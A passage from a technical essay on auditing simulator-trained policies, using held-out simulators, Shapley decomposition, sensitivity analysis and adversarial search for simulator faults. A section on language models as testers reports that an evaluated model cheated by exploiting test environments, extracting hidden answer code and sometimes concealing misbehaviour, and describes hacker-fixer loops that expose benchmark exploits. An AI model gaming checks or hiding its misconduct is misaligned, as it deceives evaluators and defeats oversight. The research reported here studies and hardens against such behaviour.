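Averaging the scores in each row would be a poor way to choose a policy. In the AI Economist matrix, the learned tax and the Saez tax both average 341 across the six populations, which hides the learned tax's failure at η = 0.27. The average also gives most weight to whichever agents earn most. Gains over the status quo avoid the problem of scale. With the U.S. federal tax as the status quo, the held-out columns become:

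| Tax | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | 10× randomness | 100× randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned on the original agents | −1% | +4% | −18% | −1% | +7% |
| Saez | −6% | −2% | +26% | −2% | +5% |
| Robust training | +1% | +3% | +9% | −1% | +8% |

An auditor can then require the policy to meet two conditions. It must rank above the status quo in a clear majority of the independent simulators, counting simulators that share assumptions as one. Its worst-case loss must also stay within a limit that the government sets before the test. If several policies meet both conditions, the auditor prefers the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

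As an illustration, we can treat the five columns as if they were independent and set the limit at a 2% loss. The learned tax beats the federal tax in only two columns and loses 18% in one, so it fails. The Saez tax also wins in only two and loses up to 6%, so it fails too. The robust tax wins in four, and its worst loss is about 1%, so it passes.

However, the robust tax's developers used the η = 0.27 column to select it. Without that column, the case for it is much weaker. Its worst case is almost the same as the ordinary learned tax's, a loss of about 1.5%, and it wins in three of the four remaining columns, while the ordinary learned tax wins in two. Small differences in rank also deserve little weight. At 10 times the original randomness, the robust tax scores 266 ± 2 and the federal tax 270 ± 1, a difference that could be due to chance.

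### When the held-out simulator is the one that is wrong

The main objection to this check is that an auditor who relies on it will reject good policies if the held-out simulator is worse than the planner's own. The most random population in the AI Economist matrix had 100 times the usual reward for randomness. A government has little reason to drop a tax just because it would fail with taxpayers who behave almost at random.

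Judging a policy by its worst result across simulators rejects more good policies as simulators are added. If each of five simulators has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a good policy, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. With ten simulators, it is 65%. With enough simulators, an auditor using this rule would approve almost nothing, and keeping a bad status quo also harms people.

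The weight given to a simulator's result should depend on how well the simulator separates good policies from bad ones. Suppose that half of all candidate policies would improve on the status quo, roughly the success rate in Doroudi's review of teaching policies. If a simulator passes 80% of the good policies and 30% of the bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a policy is good from 50% to 73%, and a fail lowers it to 22%. If it passes 55% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones, a pass raises the chance only to 55%, and a fail lowers it only to 45%. Rejecting every policy that fails on the second simulator would discard 45% of the good policies, even though a fail is almost no evidence that a policy is bad.

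A held-out simulator should therefore have to pass a test before a policy's failure on it can block deployment. The auditor can require the simulator to reproduce outcomes under the status quo policy and to predict the effect of at least one past reform that its builders did not use for fitting. If it can't do this, a policy's failure on it is only a reason to investigate. The auditor should set the test before anyone sees how the policy scores, because a team whose policy has just failed will usually be able to find something wrong with the simulator.

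## Finding which behavioural assumption produces the gain

If a policy loses its gain on a held-out simulator, some difference between that simulator and the planner's caused the loss, but the two may differ in dozens of ways. To find the cause, the auditor can replace the behavioural assumptions in the planner's simulator and see when the gain disappears.

### Swapping assumptions

The auditor first lists the simulator's assumptions, including what it leaves out. In Trott and colleagues' COVID-19 simulator, for example, infections never cross state lines and nobody catches the virus twice.

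Each assumption then needs a defensible alternative, one that an informed critic might believe. For example, infections could spread between states at a rate estimated from travel data. Switching a behaviour off is often not defensible. Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, criticize an earlier study for measuring each cause of badly allocated capital by setting the other causes to zero. One of those causes, firms' uncertainty about their future productivity, must be above zero for the model to make sense.

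For each replacement, the auditor lets the agents adapt, scores the new policy and the status quo on the same random seeds, and records the difference between their scores.

Some alternative assumptions have their own parameters. If simulated people can evade tax, the simulator needs a probability of getting caught, which has no meaning in a version without evasion. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a farming simulator, where the dose of a second fertilisation exists only if the farmer fertilises at least twice. Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues warn that filling in default values for inactive parameters hides the influence of the decision that activates them. The auditor should therefore swap evasion and its parameters together.

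### Keeping the policy fixed or optimizing again

Changing an assumption and scoring the same policy again shows whether the policy's gain depends on that assumption. We can then rerun the optimization under the changed assumption to see whether the planner would have chosen a different policy.

The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a planner chooses a tax rate of 50%, with a gain of 8. Under another assumption, the same rate still gains 7, but a new search finds that 35% gains 12, so the gain is robust but the choice of rate is not. Under a third assumption, a new search might return 50% again with a gain of only 0.5, in which case only the choice of rate is robust.

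*Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) re-optimizes policy in Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather food on a grid, and finds that the best policy depends strongly on the agents' maximum metabolic rate and on how much they pollute. *Mortality containment vs. economics opening* (2020) similarly recalculates the best level of lockdown while varying one parameter of an epidemic model at a time. These results show how much the best policy depends on the model, but a government about to adopt a particular policy also needs to know how that policy scores under each alternative version of the model.

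A learned policy is usually a rule that responds to conditions, so it can choose different settings in an altered simulator. In Trott and colleagues' robustness test, for example, both restrictions and payments changed. The auditor should score the rule itself if the government will follow it, or replay the settings it chose in the original simulator if the government will announce a schedule in advance.

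### Why changing one assumption at a time misleads

Suppose a tax policy has a simulated gain of 10. Assumption A is that high earners can't move income abroad, and assumption B is that they don't cut their working hours. The auditor scores the fixed policy under all four combinations of keeping or relaxing each assumption.

| | B kept | B replaced |
|---|---|---|
| A kept | 10 | 3 |
| A replaced | 2 | 1 |

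Replacing only assumption A lowers the gain by 8 points, and replacing only assumption B lowers it by 7. These add up to 15, more than the whole gain of 10. With both replaced, the gain is 1. Restoring only A then adds 2, and restoring only B adds 1, which leaves 6 of the 10 points unexplained. The separate effects don't sum to the combined effect because high earners need only one way to escape the tax, so blocking one has little effect while the other is open.

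The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, solves this by averaging each assumption's contribution over the orders in which the auditor could restore them. A adds 2 if it comes first (from 1 to 3) and 8 if it comes second (from 2 to 10), so its average contribution is 5. B adds 1 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its average is 4. These averages and the base of 1 add up to 10.

For n assumptions, the contribution of assumption i is

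φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the gain when the auditor keeps only the assumptions in S, |S| is their number, and the sum covers every set S that excludes i. Kwon and colleagues note that no other division satisfies four conditions at once:

- The contributions add up to the total change.
- An assumption that never changes the result contributes zero.
- Two assumptions with identical effects contribute equally.
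- If the result is the sum of two parts, such as a health score and an economic score, each contribution is the sum of its contributions to the parts.

The third condition makes the method split interactions equally. In the example, the interaction is 10 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 6, so A and B each get 3. The equal split is a convention, so the auditor should publish the four scores as well as the shares. The shares also depend on the alternatives. If the replacement for A let people move only a little income abroad, A would account for less of the gain.

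### Reducing the number of combinations

Ten assumptions have 1,024 combinations, and the auditor must score two policies under each. Grouping related assumptions reduces the number of combinations. Kwon and colleagues put six parameters of a model of workers' job choices into three groups, which cut 64 combinations to eight. They also show how to use weighted least squares to estimate the contributions from a sample of combinations.

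An auditor can still calculate bounds on a change's contribution when some results are missing. In a published study of trade reforms in Colombia, three changes together raised exports' share of revenue to 2.5 times its original level, but the study gave results for only four of the six intermediate combinations. Kwon and colleagues placed limits on the two missing results and found that lower non-tariff trade costs accounted for at least 65% of the increase.

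Noise in the scores carries over to the contributions, so each contribution needs an error margin. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) compares a network of AI agents with human networks by replacing four features of the AI network with values from the human networks, in all 16 combinations. It recalculates the contributions on 10,000 random resamples of the data to get 95% intervals.

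### Results from economic models

Kwon and colleagues also used the method to study why the return on capital varies about twice as much between firms in China as in the United States. They replaced the American values of eight parameters with the Chinese ones. Distortions that discourage investment by more productive firms accounted for 54% of the difference, larger productivity shocks for 36%, and permanent differences in how distortions affect firms for 26%. These shares add up to more than 100% because other parameters had negative shares.

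The size of a parameter's change was a poor guide to its effect. The cost of adjusting investment differed about tenfold between the countries, while the persistence of productivity differed only slightly (0.93 versus 0.91), yet each had a share of about −13%. An auditor therefore can't dismiss an assumption just because its alternative looks almost the same.

An auditor can also compare simulated responses with what people actually did. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) explains errors in forecasts of loan losses this way. It starts with the actual rates of default, loss after default and early repayment, then swaps in the model's estimates in every combination. Doing the same for a past tax reform could show which simulated response caused the simulator's error. That would be evidence about the simulator's accuracy, whereas swapping one assumption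 for another shows only how the gain depends on the assumption.

### Variance-based sensitivity analysis

Many assumptions are matters of degree, such as an elasticity that could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Variance-based sensitivity analysis draws all the uncertain quantities at random from their ranges, runs the simulator for each draw, and divides the variance of the result among the quantities. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, describe two indices for each quantity X_j, where Y is the result:

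S_j = Var(E[Y | X_j]) / Var(Y)

T_j = E[Var(Y | all quantities except X_j)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index, S_j, is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of X_j. The total index, T_j, is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned the true values of all the other quantities. If the quantities are independent, T_j − S_j is the share due to interactions between X_j and the others.

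In the tax example, suppose A and B each have an even chance of being true. The four possible gains have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12.5. The average gain is 6.5 if A is true and 1.5 if it is false. These two averages have a variance of 6.25, which is half the total, so A's first-order index is 0.50. B's is 0.32. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.18, so the total indices are 0.68 for A and 0.50 for B. A study that settled A would therefore reduce the uncertainty more, on average, than one that settled B.

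Unlike Shapley values, which divide up the gain, these indices divide up the uncertainty. If the auditor were almost certain that A was true, A's index would be close to zero even though half the gain still depended on A.

It is important to vary all the quantities together. With ten quantities, changing one at a time from a central point tests only points inside a sphere that fills 0.25% of the space of possible combinations, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) point out in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. They found that 34% of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed analysed sensitivity one factor at a time. They add that analysts who vary everything together nearly always discover errors in the model. They warn that modellers may narrow the ranges to get a more convenient answer, so someone other than the policy's developers should set the ranges.

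The usual design needs N(k + 1) runs for k quantities and N random draws. With ten quantities and 1,000 draws, it needs 11,000 runs per policy. If each run included retraining the AI Economist's agents for a billion steps, the total would be 11 trillion steps. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) cites a COVID-19 model that needed more than 10,000 runs to analyse two to four of its 14 parameters.

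A surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, can reduce the computation needed, but it may smooth over a narrow fault that the planner exploited. The same survey reports that one method, eFAST, wrongly counted random noise in the parameters' total sensitivity indices. Averaging results over several random seeds for each parameter draw reduces that noise.

### Sensitivity of the outcome and sensitivity of the gain

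*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) analyses wealth inequality under a wealth tax, using eight parameters and about 1,150 runs. Differences in people's returns on wealth had a total sensitivity index of about 0.61, while tax avoidance and emigration had indices of about 0.05 to 0.06 each. A second analysis of the same size gave values nearer 0.13 for these two behaviours, so about 1,150 runs are too few to measure small indices precisely.

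The auditor should use the gain over the status quo as the result, Y, rather than the level of inequality. Even precise sensitivity indices for the level wouldn't show whether avoidance matters to the tax's effect. Suppose returns on wealth move the inequality index by 0.20 with or without the tax, while the tax lowers it by 0.02 without avoidance and not at all with it. Avoidance then explains very little of the variation in inequality but determines whether the tax reduces it.

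The analysis can also overlook a mechanism that the model leaves out. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) tests a macroeconomic model by varying its parameters. The parameters that control how agents switch behaviour hardly affected unemployment, with at most 3 of 15 pairs of values producing significantly different results at the end. For the tax rate, all 15 pairs did, and higher taxes always meant more unemployment and less growth. A planner that used this model to reduce unemployment would therefore set the tax rate to zero.

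According to the paper, taxes reduce firms' funds for investment, and this version of the model has no stabilizing effect strong enough to compensate. The auditor could not discover this by varying the switching parameters and would have to add a stronger stabilizing effect as an alternative assumption.

### Reducing a learned policy to a readable rule

It is easier to list the relevant assumptions if the auditor can see what the policy responds to, but a neural network's weights are hard to read. Trott and colleagues avoided the problem by training a simpler policy. The probability that a state chooses restriction level j is proportional to

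exp(Σ o_k W_kj + b_j)

where the o_k are inputs such as the number of infected people, the W_kj are learned weights, and b_j is the state's own preference for that level. The weights favour stricter levels as more people are susceptible or infected, and milder ones as more have recovered or had a vaccine.

The learned policies also strongly favour milder restrictions as time passes. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might reduce or remove this reliance on elapsed time. It is suspect partly because vaccinations in the simulator always begin after 12 January 2021 and continue at a fixed rate, so the policy could learn when to expect them from the date alone. In a real epidemic, nobody knows that date in advance. An auditor could change the vaccination start date and re-score the policy without retraining it.

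If the policy is a neural network, the auditor can approximate it in three steps:

1. Run the policy many times and record what it observed and which settings it chose.
2. Fit a short rule to these records, such as a small decision tree.
3. Run the short rule in the simulator in place of the network and compare their gains.

Suppose the network gains 10, and a rule that raises the top tax rate whenever builders have stocked up on materials gains 9. Most of the gain then depends on simulated builders continuing to stock up even though a tax rise always follows. Real builders would probably learn not to. If the rule gained only 2, it would leave most of the gain unexplained, however closely its settings matched the network's.

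Trott and colleagues caution that a plausible explanation may not hold in new conditions. Individual weights can also be misleading when inputs are correlated. For example, elapsed time and the number of vaccinated people both rise during the simulation, so training can put weight on either with much the same result.

### Finding when welfare diverges

The auditor can also compare how the simulated agents' behaviour develops under the old and new policies, starting from the same conditions and using the same random seeds. The differences in behaviour just before welfare diverges point to the assumption behind the gain.

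In the COVID-19 simulator, restrictions affect unemployment immediately but transmission only after 29 days. The learned policies' stricter start therefore raises unemployment first and can reduce deaths only later. A difference in deaths within the first 29 days would suggest a bug. A later difference depends on the assumption that early restrictions reduce transmission as much as the fitted line predicts.

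To locate the gain more exactly, the auditor can run the old policy until day t, then switch to the new one, and repeat this for different values of t. If switching on day 60 instead of day 0 removes most of the gain, then most of the gain depends on using the new policy during those first 60 days.

Sometimes a policy's effect passes from one group to another, as when Zheng and colleagues found that taxing the most skilled builder lowered other agents' incomes. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses Shapley values to divide the effect of one changed action among the agents whose reactions transmit it. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses Shapley values, to attribute an extreme outcome to particular agents' actions at particular times.

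### Judging the assumption

Tracing a gain to an assumption doesn't show that the assumption is wrong, since high earners may really keep their income at home. To test it, the auditor needs observations of real people under the policy's own settings. A study of a tax rise from 40% to 45% is weak evidence about a rise to 80%. The people and the period should match too. Moving income abroad takes time, so a study of a tax's first year may underestimate how many people eventually do it.

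The auditor should then report the gain with every unsupported assumption replaced. If field evidence supports B at the proposed tax rate but nobody has studied A at that rate, the reported gain is 2. Subtracting A's Shapley contribution from the total would give 5, but none of the simulator's four versions produces that gain.

When the evidence is incomplete, the auditor can assign a probability to each assumption. If A has a 60% chance of being true and B has an independent 50% chance, the expected gain is 4.5, but there is a 70% chance that the gain is 3 or less. If the evidence contradicts A, the developers should repair the simulator before running the planner again. If there is no evidence on A at the proposed rate, more simulation can't provide it.

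## Using the optimizer to find and repair faults in the simulator

A planner that exploits its simulator has also located a fault in it. Developers can therefore run optimizers to find faults, repair them and search again before anyone relies on the simulator to choose a policy.

### Miller's attempt to break World3

In *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, Miller (1998) used genetic algorithms, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, to run a simple automatic search for conditions under which a model's conclusions no longer hold.

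Miller tested World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, which simulates population, industry and resources from 1900 to 2100. American Scientist (2012) describes a standard run in which nonrenewable resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population then decline steeply. Miller's search uncovered small but powerful nonlinear effects that may be weak points in the model.

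Such a search may find combinations of parameters that sensitivity analysis misses. Suppose the collapse disappeared only if five parameters were all in the top tenth of their plausible ranges. Changing one parameter at a time would never reveal this. A random draw would hit the combination once in 100,000 tries, so an analysis with 11,000 runs would probably miss it. A search that keeps any setting that delays the collapse a little could find it in far fewer runs. But if four of the five parameters made no difference without the fifth, the search would have few small improvements to build on and might do no better than chance.

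Finding the combination would show the developers which five numbers to measure more carefully. It wouldn't prove the model wrong, since the real values might match it.

### Choosing what the search rewards

It makes sense to rule out crude faults before running the optimizer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with simple scripted policies, such as one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one known to be bad. If these produce impossible results, the simulator is wrong. One bug it lists for simulated communication networks is computing throughput from the data users tried to send instead of the data that arrived. A tax simulator would have the same bug if it counted tax assessed as tax paid.

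The simplest objective for the search is the planner's own objective, simulated welfare. Maximizing it finds the exploits that a planner would find, but misses faults that yield slightly less simulated welfare than the best one, and faults that make good policies look bad.

The auditor can instead reward violations of a rule that any realistic simulation should satisfy. *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (2025) does this for models built in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. It searches for inputs that make a model violate a written requirement, using simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. The researchers applied it to 60 combinations of models and requirements tables, with a fixed limit on each search.

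For a tax simulator, the rule might be that people who keep less than a tenth of their wage don't work full time. The search would then maximize the hours these people work. If the simulated agents never learned to work less at tax rates above 90%, the search would soon find a rate of, say, 95%.

Another possible objective is disagreement between two simulators, A and B:

D(p) = |G_A(p) − G_B(p)|

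Here G is the gain over the status quo that each simulator predicts for policy p. In the earlier tax example, one model has a constant exponent and the other has an exponent that rises once the tax rate passes 40%. Their revenue predictions differ by 109 points at the planner's choice of 80%. A search for the rate where they differ most goes further, to about 93%, where the difference is 140 points. The planner would not choose that rate, but the same fault is easier to see there. The models agree exactly at rates up to 40%, so a government that stays in that range doesn't need to know which is right.

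A simulator that guides repairs in this way no longer counts as held out, because the repairs bring the planner's simulator closer to it.

### Finding more than one exploit

An optimizer tends to find the same few exploits however often the auditor runs it. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) report an example from the games company Electronic Arts in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*. They tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26 by using reinforcement learning to train a simulated forward to score. Twenty runs with different random seeds all ended in one of two patterns, a snapshot from the left of the goal (nine runs) or a backhand from the right (eleven).

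Fuchs and colleagues then trained forwards one after another and gave no reward for goals that resembled an earlier forward's. Two goals counted as similar if they came from the same type of shot, taken within 2 metres of each other. In two experiments of ten rounds each, this method found both of the original patterns and eight more. When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The developers still had to review each strategy, because a strategy can score often without being an exploit.

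The researchers also restricted the forward to roughly what a person with a game controller could do. The forward could act only on every fifth frame, and the program smoothed its stick movements. A search over tax policies needs similar limits, or it will use up computing time on schedules no government could administer.

Similarity is harder to define for tax policies than for hockey shots. Tax rates of 80% and 93% both exploit the constant exponent, even though they look different. The auditor should therefore group policies by the behaviour that produces their gains, for example by checking which gains disappear when the same assumption changes.

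Using several kinds of optimizer also helps. A gradient method gets no useful slope from a sudden jump in the simulator's output, such as one caused by rounding, but an evolutionary algorithm can find it by chance. A language model can read the simulator's code and look for mistakes directly.

### Language models as testers

Capable language models exploit scoring programs even when the task forbids it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some cases, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6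 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of setup.

METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
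|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. An auditor who discards every simulated run that contains an exploit could likewise lose the most informative runs.

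*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) puts this tendency to use. A "hacker" model tries to pass a task without solving it, and a "fixer" then patches the code that checks the answer. The researchers first examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%, without seeing the checking code. Many of these tasks had several exploits, and each patch led the hacker to new ones. The researchers gave the hacker the checking code so that it would find more exploits. An auditor should likewise let a language-model tester read the simulator's code, especially if the planner is a language model that can read it too.

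### From a strange policy to a diagnosis

Suppose the search returns a ten-year tax schedule with seven brackets that greatly reduces inequality without reducing output. Nobody can see what is wrong by reading 70 tax rates, but the auditor can return them to their status quo values one at a time, keeping each change if the strange result persists. The auditor can shorten the run and remove agents in the same way. What remains might be one worker who faces a flat 95% tax for one year, keeps $1.25 of a $25 hourly wage and still works 40 hours a week.

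Experts on labour markets can judge that case in seconds. The auditor should show them the behaviour without the policy's score and ask whether real people would act this way. The auditor should also include some cases from real data, to measure how often the experts call real behaviour implausible.

Experts can be wrong about something new. *AI Finds A Way* quotes David Silver of DeepMind on a move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Go players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have made a mistake, but the move helped to win the game. The result of a Go game settles whether a surprising move was a mistake, but settling the same question about a surprising tax policy requires evidence about real taxpayers.

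### Repairing a model from judgements of realism

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) turns such judgements into repairs. The method looks for situations where an ensemble of three world models disagrees. It generates several possible next states from those situations, and a judge picks the most realistic. Training then makes the chosen state more likely under the models. After each round, the method measures the disagreement again and asks the judge about situations where it remains high.

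If a model gives next states x and y probabilities T(x) and T(y), the method treats the chance that a judge prefers x as

P(x preferred to y) = T(x) / (T(x) + T(y))

Suppose a faulty maze model gives a 60% chance of passing through a wall and a 20% chance of stopping at it. The formula then gives only a 25% chance that the judge finds stopping more realistic. When the judge chooses stopping, training raises the probability of stopping relative to that of passing through.

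The question put to the judge matters. A person asked which of two routes is better may prefer the one that cuts through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and training on that answer would reinforce the fault.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues repaired models of mazes of four sizes, using 1,600 comparisons for each. The table shows the percentage of moves the models predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before repair | Questions about random situations | RENEW |
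|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Targeting the questions also avoided making the model worse in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where random questions raised its error from 0.038 to 0.043 and RENEW's targeted ones cut it to 0.026. But random questions worked better on two simple control tasks when each question compared two candidates. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to learn a model from scratch, since it took about a million to match 1,000 observed transitions.

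All these experiments used a program that knew the true rules as the judge, so they don't show how well people would do in that role. They also measured how accurately the repaired models predict, not whether a planner could still exploit them. A 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of position and move, so an accuracy of 97.2% could leave about 11 of them wrong, and a single error that lets the planner move through a wall is enough for it to exploit the model.

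For policy simulators, the method can find only the faults that a judge can recognize. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target coarse, obvious errors, such as objects passing through each other. Economists could reject the worker who keeps $1.25 an hour just as easily, but they can't tell by looking at simulated households whether a tax rise would make 3% or 6% of high earners emigrate.

### Patches that leave the cause in place

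The quickest repair for the 95% tax is to forbid rates above 90%. But the agents still haven't learned to respond to taxes they rarely encountered in training, and the planner may find another such tax, perhaps a 70% rate on the lowest bracket alone. Retraining the agents on a wider range of taxes would address the cause. Cheney's team made both kinds of repair to its soft-robot simulator. It raised the minimum body size, which only kept evolution away from the fault, and changed the time-step calculation, which addressed the fault itself.

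An auditor can test whether a repair has fixed the cause of the fault or only the 95% case. If lack of training explains the fault, then before the repair the agents should also respond too weakly to other unusual taxes, including some that no search has returned. A repair that fixes the cause should correct those responses too.

Repairs can also create faults. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) examined this for trained agents rather than simulators. Fuzz testing feeds a program many generated inputs to make it fail. The researchers retrained agents on the failures found by one testing method, then tested them with others. Retraining on failures from most methods made the agents more robust, but retraining on those from CureFuzz made them 47.8% less robust to random testing.

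After each repair, the team should rerun the old exploits, check that the simulator still reproduces the historical data, and then search for new exploits with optimizers and starting conditions that were not used in the repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) follows a similar procedure for scoring programs, checking that agents can still complete the tasks legitimately and testing the repaired programs against stronger agents kept out of the repair loop. For a tax simulator, past reforms with known effects can replace the legitimate solutions.

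### When to stop searching

The hacker-fixer loop ends when the hacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out. These stopping rules are practical, but a different optimizer might still find exploits.

Statistics can't remove that limit. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next run will find a new fault by dividing the number of faults found exactly once by the number of runs. The 20 ordinary hockey runs produced only two patterns, one nine times and the other eleven, so the estimate is zero. That may well have been about right for a 21st run of the same method, but a different method found eight more strategies.

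Even for one method, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If n independent runs find no new fault, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another run would find one is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 14% after 20 clean runs, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

Planting faults gives a better estimate of how well the search works. Someone outside the search team puts 20 faults, a mix of bugs and wrong behavioural assumptions, into copies of the simulator. If the search finds 16 of them, its detection rate is about 80%. If it has also found eight real faults, there are probably about ten in total, with about two of them still undiscovered. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for mistakes that nobody has thought of.

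If the tester is a language model, the auditor should also check the logs of its runs instead of relying on the model's own report. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and warns that if future models misbehave much less visibly, they may have learned to evade detection.

A defensible stopping rule compares the test search with the planner's search. The team should fix it before the first round and stop only when the following conditions hold:

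- The latest search used every kind of optimizer that the planner uses, with the same access to the code and several times as many evaluations.
- It found no new faults that could, alone or together, account for the policy's claimed gain. An exploit worth 0.1% is a poor reason to continue if the policy claims 5%.
- It found nearly all the planted faults large enough to matter.
- The simulator has passed the checks on past data and reforms since its last repair.

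The planner must then search again in the repaired simulator, and its new policy must go through the earlier checks. If the planner gets a larger budget or a more capable language model, a new test search is needed, because the old one is no longer stronger than the planner.

The team should also decide in advance when to stop repairing the simulator. If they find as many serious faults in the fifth round as in the first, the simulator isn't fit for choosing a policy, and the money would be better spent on new data or a different model.

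## Keeping the new policy close to the existing one

A simulator still contains errors after its developers have fixed every fault they could find. A government can limit the harm from these errors by restricting how far the planner may move from the existing policy.

### Why the status quo makes a good anchor

The status quo is the only policy whose real outcomes the government has observed. The simulator therefore only has to predict how outcomes would differ under a new policy, and any error that affects both policies equally cancels out. Suppose real output under the status quo is 100, but the simulator gives 110, and it gives 118 under a new policy. If it overstates both by 10, the real gain is 8, the same as the simulated gain. Equal errors are more likely when the policies are similar, since most people face nearly the same incentives under both.

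Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for policies optimized in a learned model:

real gain ≥ simulated gain − |error for the new policy| − |error for the old policy|

In the example, this guarantees only 8 − 10 − 10 = −12, because the bound allows for errors in opposite directions. To reduce the error for the old policy, the researchers correct the model with real data recorded under that policy:

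next state = observed next state + f(s, a) − f(s_obs, a_obs)

Here f is the model's average prediction, s and a are the simulated state and action, and s_obs and a_obs are the recorded ones. The corrected forecast takes only the change from the model and adds it to the recorded outcome. If unemployment was actually 6%, and the model predicts 7% under the old policy and 7.4% under the new one, the corrected forecast is 6.4%.

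If the old policy doesn't choose its actions at random, the corrected model's error on that policy shrinks to zero as real data accumulate, however bad the original model is. Fröhlich and colleagues tested the correction on four simulated control tasks, each in two physics programs. The correction made little difference in one program, but in the other the planner found good policies with it and made almost no progress without it.

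The correction does not remove the error for the new policy. In the earlier tax example, the simulator is already right at the status quo rate of 30%, so the correction is zero and the forecast for an 80% rate stays just as wrong. The researchers say their method suits only policies that change slowly. A government also has only one history instead of many recorded runs, so its corrected forecasts would carry over one-off events in that history, such as a bank failure.

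### Blending the old policy with the new one

A simple way to limit the change is to mix the two policies:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

The new policy can be the blend (1 − α)π + απ′, where π is the current policy, π′ is the planner's proposal, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used this blend in conservative policy iteration and proved a lower bound on how much it improves the policy.

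Their result depends on the policy advantage, A. This is the average benefit of letting π′ choose one action and then returning to π, measured in the states that occur under π. If ε is the largest benefit or loss of this kind in any state, then for every α

gain ≥ [α / (1 − γ)] × [A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

A larger α leads more often to states that are uncommon under the current policy, where π′ may do badly. For small α, this penalty grows in proportion to α², while the benefit grows in proportion to α, so a small enough step improves the policy whenever A is positive. The step α = (1 − γ)A/(4R), where R is the largest possible reward, guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R).

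This guaranteed step is tiny. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, α is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. According to the same bound, adopting the proposal outright could lower the value by 0.8 or more.

The guarantee also requires A to be positive in reality, but a planner usually estimates A in the simulator. If that estimate has the wrong sign, each step does harm, although a small step does little. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes that conservative policy iteration can fail to improve a policy when the value estimates are very inaccurate. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of the method keeps its per-step guarantee when the values are approximated, as they are in planners that use neural networks.

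Under this formula, blending a 30% tax rate with an 80% rate at α = 0.1 means charging 80% a tenth of the time and 30% the rest of the time. A government would almost certainly prefer to charge the weighted average, 35%, all the time. That is also safer if the simulator's error lies at extreme rates, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Using records of past decisions

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid the simulator altogether. The user sets a minimum performance, normally that of the current policy, and an acceptable risk δ. The program uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. In the test, it multiplies the result of each recorded run by

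w = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The program gives more weight to runs that the new policy would have made more likely. It then calculates a lower confidence limit for the new policy's performance and returns the policy only if that limit is above the minimum. The probability that it returns a policy whose performance is below the minimum is at most δ.

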